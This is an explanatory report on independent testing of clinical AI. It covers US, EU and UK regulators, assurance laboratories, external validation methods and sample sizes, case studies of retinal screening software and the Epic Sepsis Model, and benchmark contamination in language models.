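A good reviewer working from the developer's file will notice that a trial was too small, that the reference standard was weak, or that the data do not support the claim on the label. The reviewer will have much more trouble noticing omissions. For example, the developer may have left out a run that went badly, or not mentioned that the tested version differs from the one on sale. Evaluators who test the product on their own cases have less need to trust the developer, but they need suitable cases with correct answers, clinicians'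 time and a working copy of the product.

Outside review failed at the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which for years filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified its quality system. (A notified body is a private organisation that a European state designates to assess whether products meet EU law.) The auditors announced their visits and checked documents, and the company hid the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old law to make surprise inspections or examine the devices.

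### Six kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | What it usually does | Who chooses it | Who pays | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA staff | Review the maker's file | The law | Taxpayers and makers' fees | Yes |
| FDA-accredited reviewer | Reviews the maker's file | The maker | The maker | No, the FDA decides |
| EU notified body | Reviews the file and audits the maker | The maker | The maker | Yes, by refusing a certificate |
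| Assurance laboratory | Runs its own tests | A developer or hospital | A developer or hospital | No |
| Academic group | Runs its own tests | The group itself | Research funders, sometimes the maker | No |
| Hospital | Tests on its own patients' data | The hospital itself | The hospital | Only on its own premises |

Under a 1997 US law, accredited private organisations can do the first review of some low- and moderate-risk 510(k) applications. The reviewer sends a recommendation to the FDA, which makes the decision. This can save time, but it produces no new evidence because the reviewer reads the same file that FDA staff would have read.

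The FDA also accredits laboratories that test devices for electrical safety and for harmful reactions between materials and the body, and it accepts their results with less paperwork. The scheme does not cover an algorithm's diagnostic accuracy, but it shows that the FDA can rely on an outside laboratory paid by the device's maker.

Academic groups and hospitals do not need a regulator's appointment to test clinical AI. For example, University of Michigan researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model on their own hospital's patients. An assurance laboratory would do similar testing as a service for many products and clients.

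In the United States and Europe, the evaluators that can keep a product off the market mostly review documents rather than test the product themselves. Most of the organizations that do run tests have no power to block a product. A stricter system could give regulators the means to test or give the testers' results legal force.

### Who pays and who chooses

An evaluation can be sound even if the maker pays for it. Makers pay the FDA a fee for each 510(k) application, about $26,000 in fiscal year 2026 and less for small businesses. The fee is the same whether or not the FDA clears the product, and a maker denied clearance cannot get it from another regulator.

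Notified bodies compete for customers. EU law forbids them from tying assessors' pay to results and forbids manufacturers from applying to two bodies at once for the same assessment. But a strict body can still lose the next contract to a more lenient one.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment that tested this problem with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant, and the factories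 cut their pollution. The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it does not show which change mattered most. Factories differ from software companies, but the incentives are much the same.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices leaves the choice of adjudicators largely to the company applying for authorisation. Hall Render notes that the company would specify in advance the tests, the scoring rules, the pass marks and the expert adjudicators who grade the outputs. According to Innolitics, the adjudicators, including any that are language models, would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. Naming the adjudicators in advance stops a company from replacing them after a bad result, but the company could still pick lenient ones. Drawing adjudicators from a common pool would prevent this.

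Academic groups and hospitals usually decide for themselves to test a product, but they can also have a financial interest in it. A university may hold shares in a company founded on its research, and a hospital that supplied training data may receive royalties. A hospital that receives royalties from a product does not meet the definition of an independent evaluator for it, even if its staff are scrupulous.

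### Who holds the test cases and what the evaluator can see

A developer that holds the test cases can adjust its product until the product does well on them. The usual remedy is a sealed test set, made up of cases kept from the developer and used only to judge a finished version. Public question sets cannot serve this purpose for long. Innolitics lists three problems that the FDA's paper raises with them: a model may have trained on the questions, most products may score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them, and the questions may not resemble real patients.

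An evaluator can't easily keep its test cases secret when the product runs on its maker's servers, because the maker gains access to every case the evaluator sends. The evaluator can instead run the software inside its own closed system. A technical report from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2023) includes a closed environment among its designs for independent benchmarking. However, companies may fear that an evaluator will copy their software. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposes addressing this with confidential computing, in which protected hardware runs the company's software on the evaluator's data without revealing the software to the evaluator or the data to the company.

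The evaluator also needs the product as customers will get it. For a language-model system, that includes the maker's instructions to the model, the documents the system can search, and its filters for dangerous requests. A test of the foundation model alone would miss these. The FDA's paper therefore makes the final device the target of evaluation.

A device maker may know little about the foundation model inside its product. In response, the FDA has suggested voluntary master files, in which a model's developer would confidentially describe its training data, known failures, safety measures and update commitments. The device maker could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but only the FDA would need to see it, so an outside laboratory would still have to discover the model's weaknesses by testing. Innolitics notes that the FDA has asked what would make such files useful when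 model developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

### Who may publish and who may refuse release

A developer that controls publication can commission several tests and publish only the best result. If a weak product has a one-in-five chance of passing any one laboratory's test by luck, and the results are unrelated, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five. Requiring evaluators to register each test before it starts and publish whatever they find would remove this advantage. Software licences can also forbid customers from publishing performance results. A 2020 US federal rule limits such clauses for vendors of certified health-record software, but most clinical AI companies do not sell such software.

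Publishing a test result may be enough if someone who can reject the product reads it. A hospital's purchasing committee can refuse to buy a sepsis alert after seeing a bad result, but a patient with chest pain who opens a chatbot at home is unlikely to look up how it tested. For products that patients use directly, testing gives much weaker protection if a bad result can't force a delay or withdrawal.

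The power to refuse approval needs safeguards, because an evaluator that could block a competitor's product would have a reason to fail it, and one that feared a lawsuit might pass everything. A regulator can have the laboratory measure and report the results, then make the decision itself. This also lets a company challenge the decision without putting pressure on the person who graded the cases.

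### The proposal for assurance laboratories

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), a JAMA article by a group of academics, health-system leaders and officials, argued that the United States had guidance on how to evaluate health AI but no nationwide, publicly available way to do it. It proposed a network of laboratories, set up through a public-private partnership, that would test models before deployment and again as patients and sites changed, and would share reports on their performance widely.

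Brian Anderson, now CHAI's chief executive, helped write the plan, as did two federal officials, Troy Tazbaz of the FDA and Micky Tripathi, who led the government's health-records office. CHAI, which had grown out of a group of academic medical centres including Duke, Stanford and the Mayo Clinic, took up the plan. Its early members included Google and Microsoft.

According to its *Building Trust in Health AI*, CHAI planned to certify organisations that already tested AI before deployment, rather than run the laboratories itself. They would have to meet ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and follow FDA guidance on the quality of real-world data. They would measure accuracy overall and in different groups of patients, simulate deployment, study how health professionals used the product, and monitor it after release. The results would be public. To certify a laboratory,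 CHAI would also check that it had varied patient data covering long periods and could protect a vendor's intellectual property.

The proposal drew political opposition over conflicts of interest. In 2024 four Republican members of the House of Representatives wrote to the FDA to object to the idea of it handing work to laboratories tied to large technology companies and health systems. A start-up might have to submit its product to an institution building a competitor. CHAI responds that conformity with ISO 17025 helps to ensure that laboratories are free of commercial conflicts. The standard requires laboratories to identify and manage threats to their impartiality, but it does not stop them from earning their income from the companies they test. CHAI, which certifies the laboratories, also has technology companies among its members.

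The other concern in the letter was that large companies could use testing to keep small ones out. A laboratory's fee and the staff time to prepare for a test cost about the same whether a product has three customers or three hundred. But a start-up may already have to satisfy each hospital separately. A shared report could replace many of these checks if hospitals accepted it, and small hospitals would gain most because they often cannot evaluate products themselves. If every hospital still insisted on its own full evaluation, laboratory testing would only add to the start-up's costs.

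The hardest objection to answer is that results may not transfer from one hospital to another, because differences in patients, scanners and staff routines can change how well a model works. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argued in Nature Medicine in 2023 that repeated testing in each hospital should replace external validation, which tests a system on patients from places or periods not used to build it. Two of them, Michael Pencina and Nigam Shah, also helped write the JAMA proposal, so they evidently considered local testing and national laboratories compatible.

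CHAI says that its laboratories would complement local validation and monitoring. This seems right, but it means that a laboratory's report can't guarantee a product will work at every hospital. A product that passes tests on patients from ten varied hospitals might still fail in an eleventh, and a small hospital without data scientists would have trouble finding out. If a product fails those tests, though, it is a poor purchase for almost any hospital.

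It was also unclear who would supervise the laboratories. Medtech Insight's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap* reported that Tazbaz, then head of the FDA's digital health centre, said the agency had no authority to regulate them. CHAI says the private sector alone leads them, outside any government regulatory process. A hospital would therefore have to trust CHAI's certificate, and a developer that disagreed with a result could not appeal to the FDA as it might over a regulatory decision.

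Political support weakened further in 2025, when senior officials in the Trump administration's health department publicly distanced themselves from CHAI. In late 2026 US device law still did not require developers to use an assurance laboratory, and the FDA was still asking whether outside evaluators should have a role. The 2023 network was not working as planned, and Anderson was by then promoting state AI sandboxes, programmes in which companies try products under supervision and relaxed rules, to fill the evidence gap.

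Other certification schemes mostly examine organisations. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance with CHAI in September 2025 on the responsible use of AI and announced that a voluntary certification would follow. URAC, another health-care accreditor, launched an AI accreditation programme for developers and users the same year. Such schemes can check that a hospital has a committee, a monitoring plan and someone responsible for each tool, but a hospital could do all of this well and still buy an inaccurate product.

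### Notified bodies and the EU's AI Act

The EU already requires outside assessment of most clinical AI. Under the medical device regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa or higher, and its maker needs a notified body's certificate before selling it. The class rises to IIb if a decision based on the software could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

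For class IIa and IIb software, the notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines the technical files of a sample of its products. It can demand more evidence or tests. The law added unannounced audits after the breast-implant scandal. The main evidence for software is still usually the maker's own study.

Software that its maker placed in the lowest class under the old law may stay on sale until the end of 2028 without passing a notified body's review, provided that the maker applied for one by May 2024 and has not significantly changed the design. Hospitals may also build software for their own use without this review if they meet certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market would serve their patients as well. The hospital exemption resembles the separate treatment that Scott Gottlieb wants for US academic centres.

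The EU's AI Act would move notified bodies closer to actual testing. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. The same body would check the Act's requirements as part of the device assessment, and the Act gives it more power to look inside the product:

- It can have full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant to its task.
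- If the maker's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- If other ways of checking have failed, it can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters on a reasoned request.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, which the EU's legislators agreed in 2026, moving the date to 2 August 2028. The amendments also moved the date for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. That list includes emergency patient triage, but a developer can generally do its own assessment of a system that is high-risk only because its use is on the list.

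Notified bodies may never use the new powers on medical AI in the form the Act describes. In December 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the device regulation that would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where its high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The EU would instead introduce requirements through device law, and some software would move to lower risk classes. Manufacturers had complained of paying to comply with two overlapping sets of rules and of certificates that commonly took more than a year. Reducing duplicated paperwork is reasonable, but notified bodies' duty to run their own tests when the manufacturer's tests are inadequate duplicates nothing and would be worth keeping.

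### The UK's position in 2026

Great Britain's device rules still derive from the EU directives that the 2017 regulation replaced. Under them, much software falls into class I, where the maker declares that its own product conforms and no outside body reviews the evidence. Higher classes need a certificate from an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has long planned to raise the class of much medical software. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

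Britain also accepts devices that carry the EU's CE mark, until mid-2028 or mid-2030 depending on the law under which the maker obtained it. Early in 2026 the MHRA consulted on accepting them indefinitely. Accepting the mark saves companies a second assessment for a smaller market, but it makes British patients depend on how carefully European notified bodies work and on any EU decision to relax its rules.

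The MHRA's AI Airlock, a sandbox that opened in 2024, lets companies work with the regulator and health-service experts on problems of evidence, such as how to detect false statements in generated text. Taking part does not count as approval. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. As of 2026 Britain had not required independent performance testing of clinical AI as a general condition of sale, although NHS buyers can set their own evidence requirements.

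### The FDA's question about third parties

In its August 2026 paper, the FDA asks whether qualified independent third parties could take over part of the evaluation of generative devices. Arnold & Porter lists four possible jobs for them: supporting benchmark tests, maintaining the datasets, doing parts of the assessment and serving as expert clinical adjudicators. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) compares the first stage of testing to a doctor's board exam, covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and performance across different patients.

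The FDA's comparison with doctors would fit better if an outside body held the test questions and every company's product took the same test, since doctors do not write their own board exams or choose their examiners. Innolitics says the agency is considering shared benchmarks of this kind, which would also let reviewers compare scores across products.

Some of the four jobs would add more than others. An outside adjudicator can grade answers honestly and still miss a product's worst failures if the company chose easy questions. An outside keeper of the dataset protects against much more, because it controls which cases the product is tested on. A body that did both could publish comparable results, but it would need ongoing funding to replace old cases and pay clinicians.

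Reuter notes that patients, health-care providers and device companies all commented on the paper, and RAPS describes their views as competing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, representing industry, wants the FDA to develop evaluation standards with companies and standards bodies, which is different from having an outsider run the tests. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising an emergency, to any broad finding of "competency". This preference is sensible because a product could score well on average but do poorly at the one task a hospital bought it for.

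Provider groups worry about being held responsible for clinical AI. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, and that they argue the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. The makers know their products best and have the most engineers, but they also lose the most from a bad result. The providers' demand is compatible with outside evaluation, because the law could make a company responsible for proving that its device works and still require somebody else to run the decisive test.

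The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. The American Hospital Association told the FDA in a December 2025 letter that existing frameworks do not yet fully account for bias, invented output and drift in AI devices. Both positions are compatible with third-party testing, at least for high-risk products.

The FDA is also considering a petition to exempt from 510(k) review, which takes place before sale, some radiology software that detects disease, supports diagnosis or sorts urgent scans. The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit that assesses the evidence behind medical and consumer products, responded with *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), whose full title refers to an exemption from "FDA Regulation and Safeguards". If the FDA granted the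 petition, an outside laboratory could be the only outsider to examine such a product before sale, and only if the maker invited it.

### Should outside testing be compulsory?

One argument for compulsory testing is that a company that expects a bad result can decline a voluntary test. Researchers who ran a head-to-head test of retinal software could include only the companies that agreed. Buyers might treat a refusal as a bad sign, but not if most companies refuse. A company that pays for a rigorous test also takes a risk that its competitors avoid. Requiring every company to take the test would remove this disadvantage for those willing to be tested.

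Trade groups answer that device makers already work under extensive rules. According to MedTech Dive, the device makers' group AdvaMed told the FDA in comments on an earlier request that existing quality-system rules provide robust ways to validate designs and monitor products. It warned that duplicative or prescriptive requirements for performance monitoring could harm safety and innovation. The Consumer Technology Association has asked the FDA to avoid burdensome mandates and build oversight through public-private partnerships. These are arguments against badly designed requirements more than against independent testing. A quality system records whether a company followed its own procedures, and the public evidence for many cleared devices remains thin even though their makers have such systems.

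Cost is a better objection, because good test cases need patient records, experts to settle the right answers, and new material to replace cases that leak. If the evaluator charges each maker the full price, a start-up with one product suffers much more than a large company. Innolitics, whose clients would pay for the studies, argues that premarket evidence can bankrupt companies before they reach the market. A shared test set spreads the expense over many products, and governments could subsidise small firms' fees. The FDA already charges small businesses less. Neither measure helps a company whose product is too unusual for any shared test.

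Delaying a tool to test it can also hurt patients. Suppose a tool prevents serious harm to 100 patients a year if it works and harms 100 a year if it doesn't, and that an outside test takes six months and is always right. Holding back a good tool for those six months leaves 50 patients to suffer harm it would have prevented. Stopping a bad one spares 200 patients, if hospitals would otherwise take two years to notice the problem. Testing every tool then does more good than harm if more than one in five is bad. If monitoring would expose a bad tool after six months, testing spares only 50 patients, and more than half of the tools would have to be bad for testing to do more good than harm.

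The FDA's idea of accepting some uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring is a trade of this kind. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the agency's aim of a "nimble regulatory approach" that uses the least burdensome means and gives patients timely access. Innolitics' consultant strongly favours the idea, arguing that a test before release covers only one version and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

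The trade depends on hospitals noticing failures quickly, and experience suggests they may not. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before the Michigan researchers published their test in 2021. Many harms from clinical AI are also hard to see, since a patient wrongly sent home because of a program's output may never return to the same hospital. Lenz adds that, in her firm's experience, the FDA has been reluctant to accept such trades for other devices even though its guidance allows them.

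Compulsory testing is easiest to justify for products whose mistakes are severe and whose users cannot catch them, such as an autonomous system or a chatbot that tells people whether to go to an emergency department. It is hardest to justify for a program that sharpens scans for a radiologist to read. Lenz thinks the FDA's ideas for testing before release fit its existing processes, while its ideas for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. The FDA could therefore probably start by using the special controls for one dangerous type of device to require results on cases the maker has never held. Even a strict version of this rule would not cover general-purpose chatbots or most note-writing tools, because the FDA does not currently regulate them as devices.

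## Testing accuracy on cases the developer has not seen

Developers usually hold back some of their own patient records while building a system, then test the finished system on them. This test shows whether the software has done more than memorise its examples, but the held-back patients went through the same hospitals, scanners and record-keeping as the rest. External validation reduces this overlap by using patients from another period or, for a harder test, from new places. According to ITU's *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023), testing on new patients from the original hospital can show that performance is steady there, but not that it will carry over to another hospital.

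### The steps of an external validation

Before looking at any results, the evaluator specifies the intended use and software version to be tested, and the cut-off above which the software flags a patient. A cut-off chosen afterwards to suit the test patients will usually do worse on the next group.

The evaluator then writes an analysis plan that specifies the main measure, the comparator, the subgroups, the number of cases and the passing score. The plan also covers cases in which the software gives no answer. Excluding these cases makes the software look better than it is, because unreadable images often come from older or sicker patients.

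Next, the evaluator collects cases from every eligible patient at the new sites over a set period. People who pick cases by hand tend to pick clear ones, with obvious disease or none, and software does better on those than on the borderline cases that make up much of a clinic's work.

Experts then decide the right answer for each case without seeing the software's output. A radiologist who knows that the software has marked a shadow is more likely to call it a nodule, which makes the software look more accurate than it is. ITU wants evaluators to report the experts' training, how many judged each case and how they settled disagreements. The experts also need to examine patients the software did not flag. If only flagged patients have a biopsy, nobody finds the missed cancers and sensitivity looks close to 100%.

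The evaluator then compares the software's output with the right answers. Sensitivity and specificity describe performance at the chosen cut-off. For a risk score, evaluators usually also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Software can rank patients well but still give wrong probabilities, so evaluators also check calibration. Of the patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should turn out to have the condition.

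The report gives each result with its confidence interval, for the whole group and for subgroups such as older patients. The evaluator also reviews the errors, because a few surprising failures may share a cause that is not visible in the averages.

### How many patients a test needs

A sensitivity measured on few patients can be far off by chance. If the true sensitivity is p and the test includes n patients with the disease, the standard error of the measured sensitivity is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of such tests will land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Setting that distance equal to w, the largest error the evaluator will tolerate, and solving for n gives:

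n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ w²

For an expected sensitivity of 90% and a tolerance of three percentage points, the evaluator needs 385 patients with the disease (3.8416 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0009, rounded up). If 1% of people have the disease, finding that many patients takes about 38,500 consecutive people.

| Tolerance, at 90% sensitivity | Patients with the disease | People to test at 1% prevalence | People to test for the same precision in a group that makes up 10% of patients |
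|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 139 | 13,900 | 139,000 |
| ±3 points | 385 | 38,500 | 385,000 |
| ±1 point | 3,458 | 345,800 | 3,458,000 |

The last column assumes that the disease is equally common in the smaller group. A study of 38,500 people would include only about 39 sick members of that group, so its sensitivity estimate for them could be off by more than nine points either way. If the software found 90% of cases overall and 82% in the group, the evaluator could not tell whether it worked less well for them or the difference was due to chance.

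Many companies test on far fewer people. The median test in FDA summaries had 300 patients. If a fifth of them had the disease, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 90% would be nearly eight percentage points. Evaluators can reach 385 patients with the disease more cheaply by adding known cases from other hospitals, but the test then no longer has the natural mix of patients. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, so two eyes from one patient do not count as two cases. It becomes unreliable when sensitivity is close to 100%.

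### Eight retinal systems on the same images

Staff in England's diabetic eye screening programme grade more than 12 million retinal images a year. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, tested whether commercial software could assess the images first, leaving people to grade only those from patients it flagged. They used 1.2 million images from all the screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022, about 200,000 in total. They needed that many visits to measure sensitivity for proliferative retinopathy, the most serious stage, with similar precision in White, Black and south Asian patients, because it was present at only about 1% of visits.

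The researchers invited 25 companies and gave them 15 months to submit software to a secure server, which processed the images offline. They stored the human grades separately and did not share them with the companies, and no company had used the images to develop its product. Eight companies took part, and the maker of IDx-DR was among the 17 that did not. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have stayed away because they feared a poor result, so the software tested may be better than the market as a whole.

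| System | Sensitivity for disease needing referral | False alarms among patients not needing referral | Visits flagged for human grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
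| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

All eight systems had, or were seeking, the European mark for medical devices, yet a screening service using NEC's software would send human graders more than three times as many visits as one using MONA. Some of the variation between systems comes from where each company set its cut-off. But OphtAI found more disease than DRISTi with far fewer false alarms, so it was more accurate on these patients.

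The systems differed much less on severe disease, and all flagged at least 95.8% of proliferative cases. Most of the variation came from cases of mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina, and human graders also disagree on these cases.

Rudnicka and colleagues' conclusion that performance was equitable across patient groups is fair for severe disease, but less so for all disease needing referral. DRISTi detected 91.0% of cases needing referral in White patients and 83.9% in Black patients. MONA detected 90.2% in people under 30 and 76.2% in people aged 75 or over, whose cataracts and small pupils result in poorer images. Researchers might have missed these gaps in a smaller study or attributed them to chance.

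The reference standard was the programme's final human grade. Senior graders rechecked every visit where the first grader saw any retinopathy, but only 10% of those where the first grader saw none. If the first grader missed disease and nobody rechecked the visit, the study counted a system's correct detection as a false alarm.

In the commentary *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, published alongside the study, Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025) argue that comparisons like this should become the norm. Several of them also worked on the English study. They contrast it with a 2021 American study in which Lee and colleagues compared seven systems from five companies. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%, and the systems did worse than their makers had reported. The researchers withheld the systems' names at the companies'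 request, so clinics could not tell from the results which products were poor.

Cleland and colleagues would therefore admit only companies that agree in advance to have their results published under their own names. They would also publish the list of companies invited, register each study beforehand as researchers do for clinical trials, and repeat the comparison as new versions appear. The naming rule could drive away companies with weak products, unless a large buyer, such as a national screening programme, refuses to buy from those that stay out. According to The Ophthalmologist's *World-first platform sets new standard for fair and transparent AI evaluation*, the English researchers now want to host approved systems centrally, so that screening centres can send in images for analysis.

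### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis models are harder to test than eye disease models because doctors disagree about when sepsis begins, and a patient's score changes throughout a hospital stay. For their 2021 validation of the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, University of Michigan researchers studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at their medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. The model produced a score every 15 minutes. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, about 7%.

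The Michigan researchers measured an AUROC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a cut-off of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and doctors had already given many of those with sepsis timely antibiotics, so the alert added little. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, one for every 38 stays with an alert.

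In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two AUROCs. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The fall to 0.63 therefore reflects both new patients and a new reference standard, and the study cannot separate their effects.

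A later study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A result from one hospital would therefore not have been enough to establish how well the model worked at others.

Epic released a new version in 2022. It had begun the work in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version uses Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition, which requires signs of both infection and organ damage. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as locally trained, meaning that each hospital fits it to its own past patients, so a test at one hospital evaluates only that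 hospital's version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher than the old version's at every site. But the cut-off needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or get far more alerts than it expected. At those cut-offs, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

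Those percentages count each encounter once. A nurse who sees the score change every 15 minutes may care more about whether a high score now means the patient will soon have sepsis. When each score is counted separately, only 2% to 4% of high scores came within four hours of sepsis. Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats, but this does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

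The new version's accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high. They leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, in patients who met the criteria within an hour of being seen and had no blood count yet. The model was also in use during the study, so its alerts could have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect from the alerts less likely. In August 2025, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the old version.

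### When a doctor's suspicion is one of the inputs

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient looks unwell and orders a lactate test, a common check for sepsis. The order appears in the record, the model's risk score goes up, and an hour later the patient meets the definition of sepsis. The evaluator credits the model with a correct early warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis.

Another University of Michigan team, including the computer scientist Jenna Wiens, found evidence of this in Epic's first model. Its AUROC was 0.62 when they used all scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they used only scores from before the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. Wiens suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model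 faces hurdles, study finds* reported. Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence of the model's benefit to patients. Wiens and Epic could both be right, since an alert might speed up a busy ward's response to a patient whom one doctor is already worried about, even though the model would not then be detecting sepsis before doctors do.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that the usual checks miss a model's reliance on signs of doctors' judgment, such as an order for a lactate test. Evaluators look for data leakage, in which the model uses information from after the moment of prediction, such as a discharge code, but the lactate order was already in the record. External validation can miss the problem too, because doctors at the new hospital also order lactate tests when they are worried. As evidence of how powerful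 the shortcut can be, Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models given only administrative data and records of staff activity performed nearly as well as published models that used full health records.

They propose that evaluators choose in advance an observable sign that clinicians suspect the condition, such as a relevant test order or a note, and score the model only on predictions made before that sign appears. Evaluators would then repeat the analysis with other signs, because some hospitals order the test routinely and some doctors suspect the condition for hours before writing anything down. If a company claims that its model spots deterioration before clinicians do, evaluators would also have to establish whether the change was already recognisable from the record as it stood at a given hour. They could use validated rules or a structured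 review, and could limit manual review to a sample chosen in advance.

Epic's second version does much better on the simpler check. Its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. Even so, its warnings may come after clinicians would already have recommended antibiotics. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels*, 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real sepsis cases and, on average, recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At two of the four health systems using Epic's new version, the typical warning came less than five hours before that point. The comparison is rough, because clinicians reading a summary in a survey may be quicker to suspect sepsis than clinicians on a busy ward.

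### Questions that a language model met in training

A language model can score well on a medical exam because its training text included the questions and answers. Companies train foundation models on large amounts of text, much of it from the web, where students and publishers post exam questions with explanations. The maker of a clinical product built on such a model may not know which exam questions the training text included.

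Suppose a public test has 1,000 questions, of which the model has memorised 300. If it answers all of those correctly and 70% of the rest, it scores 79%, but it would score 70% on new questions of the same difficulty. Contamination can also rank products in the wrong order, because a weaker model trained on more of the test questions can outscore a better one trained on fewer.

Evaluators can check whether a model learned the test questions in training by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the scores. This is more practical than searching the training text, which evaluators may not have access to and which may contain a question only as a paraphrase or translation. Evaluators can also change one fact in an old question so that a different answer becomes correct, for example by making the patient pregnant when the usual drug is unsafe in pregnancy. A model that still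 gives the old answer may be relying on memory. If the product can search the web, evaluators have to block or record its searches during the test because it could look up the answers.

A sealed test set drawn from unpublished patient records largely prevents developers from seeing the cases before the test, until repeated use reveals its contents. It is also closer than an exam to the work the product will do.

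### Where to set the pass mark

In the English eye-screening programme, a human grader's sensitivity for disease needing referral must be above 85%. Six of the eight retinal systems met that standard, while MONA and Retmarker fell just short. DRISTi passed overall with 87.2%, but would have failed if tested only on Black patients. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest also comparing the lower end of each system's confidence interval for severe disease with the standard for human graders in each relevant group of patients.

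Most clinical AI has no such standard to adopt. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers general pass marks for risk scores. In one test, the evaluator records the same facts in a different form, such as laboratory values in other units, and fewer than 5% of the software's decisions may change. In another, the AUROC for the best-served group may exceed that for the worst-served group by no more than 0.05. The software passes a test if the whole 95% confidence interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. If the interval spans the limit, the result is inconclusive and more patients are needed.

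Under that rule, software can score above the standard and still get an inconclusive result. If it finds 87% of cases in a test with 385 sick patients, the interval runs from about 84% to 90%, so the result is inconclusive against an 85% standard. The IDx-DR trial's sensitivity result would also have been inconclusive, because its interval started at 81.8%.

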